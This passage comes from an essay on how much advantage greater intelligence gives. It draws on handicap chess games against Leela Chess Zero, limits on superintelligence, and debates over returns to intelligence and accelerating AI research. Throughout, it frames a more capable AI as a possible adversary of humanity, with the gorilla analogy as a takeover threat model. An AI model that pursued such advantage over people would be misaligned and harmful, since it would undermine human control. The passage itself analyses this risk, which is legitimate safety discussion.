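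But Stockfish was a bad choice for the test. It plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it never sets a trap that a perfect player would see through. Developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions for handicap games, designed for opponents who are good but fallible. These versions keep the position complicated, so that opponents have more chances to make mistakes. On 29 November 2025, players at a club in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2,166, far above an ordinary club player's, played 31 slow games against a version that started without a rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it was running on a home computer, playing up to 12 games at once and moving at the pace of a fast game. Everyone who beat it played almost perfectly, with at least 97%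 accuracy as measured by Stockfish.

The best estimates of a fair match now look like this, on the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation:

| What the program gives up | Slow games | Fast games |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Even against a player rated about 2,600, a strong grandmaster | Beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 14–2 |
| A rook | Even against a player rated about 2,400, an international master | Scored 75% against grandmasters from the world's top 50 |
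| Its queen, while the opponent gives up a knight | No estimate | Performed at about 2,580 |
| Its queen | No estimate | Even against a player rated between 2,300 and 2,400 |

Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura also lost a fast match at rook odds, by 9½ to 4½, and was surprised by how little the larger handicap helped him. The figure for a queen against a knight comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which offered a $300 prize to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best in the world at fast chess, won by 20 to 14.

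Skill can compensate for a large material disadvantage, but only up to a point. The best chess programs have ratings of about 3,700. Under the rating formula, such a program would be expected to score about 560 points for each point scored by a grandmaster rated 2,600 when both start with the same pieces. But in a slow game, the match is roughly equal if the program starts without one of its knights.

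Time to think also matters a great deal. At rook odds the program performed about 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones, because its opponents had less time to avoid mistakes. If the same holds outside chess, procedures that slow down important decisions would help people against a cleverer opponent. The comparison of Stockfish with Leela also shows that it is dangerous to test an AI that isn't trying to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, since the amateur's 90% would have been a very misleading guide to what a program could do.

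Chess may still overstate or understate how much intelligence matters. In a discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, participants point out that players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times as fast as we do still gets only one move at a time, while outside chess it could make a thousand moves for each of ours. A weaker party in real life can also hide, wait, make allies and gather resources before it fights, whereas a chess program without a queen has to start playing immediately. These differences suggest that intelligence is more of an advantage in the real world than in chess.

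Other differences point the opposite way. In the world, chance events and hidden facts can make a brilliant plan fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen. People who are losing can change the rules, for instance by replacing a currency that someone has forged, and they can bring in far more force than one extra rook. One participant remarked that it is "hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". The organizers in Jerusalem also had to ban computer help, because a player with an extra rook and a chess program would win easily. Nobody forbids such help outside chess. The advantage it gives is the best support chess offers for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, provided that the helper is on the player's side.

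### How much more intelligence could buy

An opponent far above us would still have limits. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds that apply to any superintelligence:

- **Physics.** No signal travels faster than light, and computation has a minimum cost in energy and a maximum speed.
- **Real time.** An experiment on a living body or an economy takes as long as it takes, unless a simulation can replace it.
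- **Physical manipulation.** Building things requires time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build.
- **Ignorance.** Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how well anyone can predict or control events.
- **Complexity.** Some problems need more computing than anyone could ever do, though approximate answers are often much cheaper.
- **Logic.** No procedure can answer certain questions in mathematics and computing.

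They warn that we can't tell from these limits whether an AI could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1750. The limits are a good reply to anyone who imagines an all-powerful machine, but a poor one to Russell, because they apply equally to people. Humans can't travel faster than light or predict the weather a year ahead, and that hasn't protected gorillas from them.

In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the more practical approach of asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task would benefit from more intelligence given what else it needs. Economists ask the same about labor. How much more a factory would produce with one more worker depends on whether it has a machine for that worker to use. Amodei's list of what else tasks need resembles that of Genewein and colleagues, but he adds constraints that come from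 people, such as laws, regulations and habits.

These other factors can matter a lot. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of experiments and trials. If an AI does the thinking a billion times as fast, the drug still takes six years, so development is only 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up further, the AI has to reduce the number of experiments or find ones that take less time. Amodei expects it to do a good deal of this. He thinks that intelligence can gradually be used to get around the other constraints, and that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

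That is a speed-up of about ten times, from systems he expects to be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. It is tiny compared with Gawdat's billion, but a country whose weapons research went ten times as fast as its rivals' would soon be far ahead of them. So even if returns to intelligence diminish steeply, the remaining advantage could still be enough to decide a conflict.

In the 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad applies the idea of diminishing returns to the growth of intelligence itself. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, maintaining the usual rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that progress stalls when one part of a process can't keep up, that physical resources run out, and that exponential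 growth in computing has often brought only steady improvement in performance, as it did in chess. He concludes that a self-improving AI's progress is unlikely to keep accelerating for long.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson agree that ideas get harder to find, but they argued in 2025 that AI progress could still accelerate if better AI systems speed up research by more than enough to compensate. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their first doubling of the total amount ever done takes 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If the first one made them 2.5 times as productive, they will finish the next in 9.6 months. If it made them only 1.5 times as productive, they will need 16 months. Progress therefore speeds up only if each doubling of research more than doubles productivity. Eth and Davidson think the evidence, though uncertain, suggests that this condition could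 well hold for AI software.

Thorstad's chip example fits their condition better than it fits his conclusion. Over roughly four decades, the number of researchers doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which is a very good return on the extra effort. But transistors don't do research, and a chip with twice as many doesn't make a researcher twice as productive. Thorstad's other points apply here, since AI research also needs experiments, and those need computers that someone has to build and power.

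If Thorstad is right, the gap between AI and people will grow more slowly and may stop growing sooner. This would give people longer to use the advantages that gorillas never had. That alone wouldn't make people safe, because they came to dominate gorillas without an intelligence explosion.
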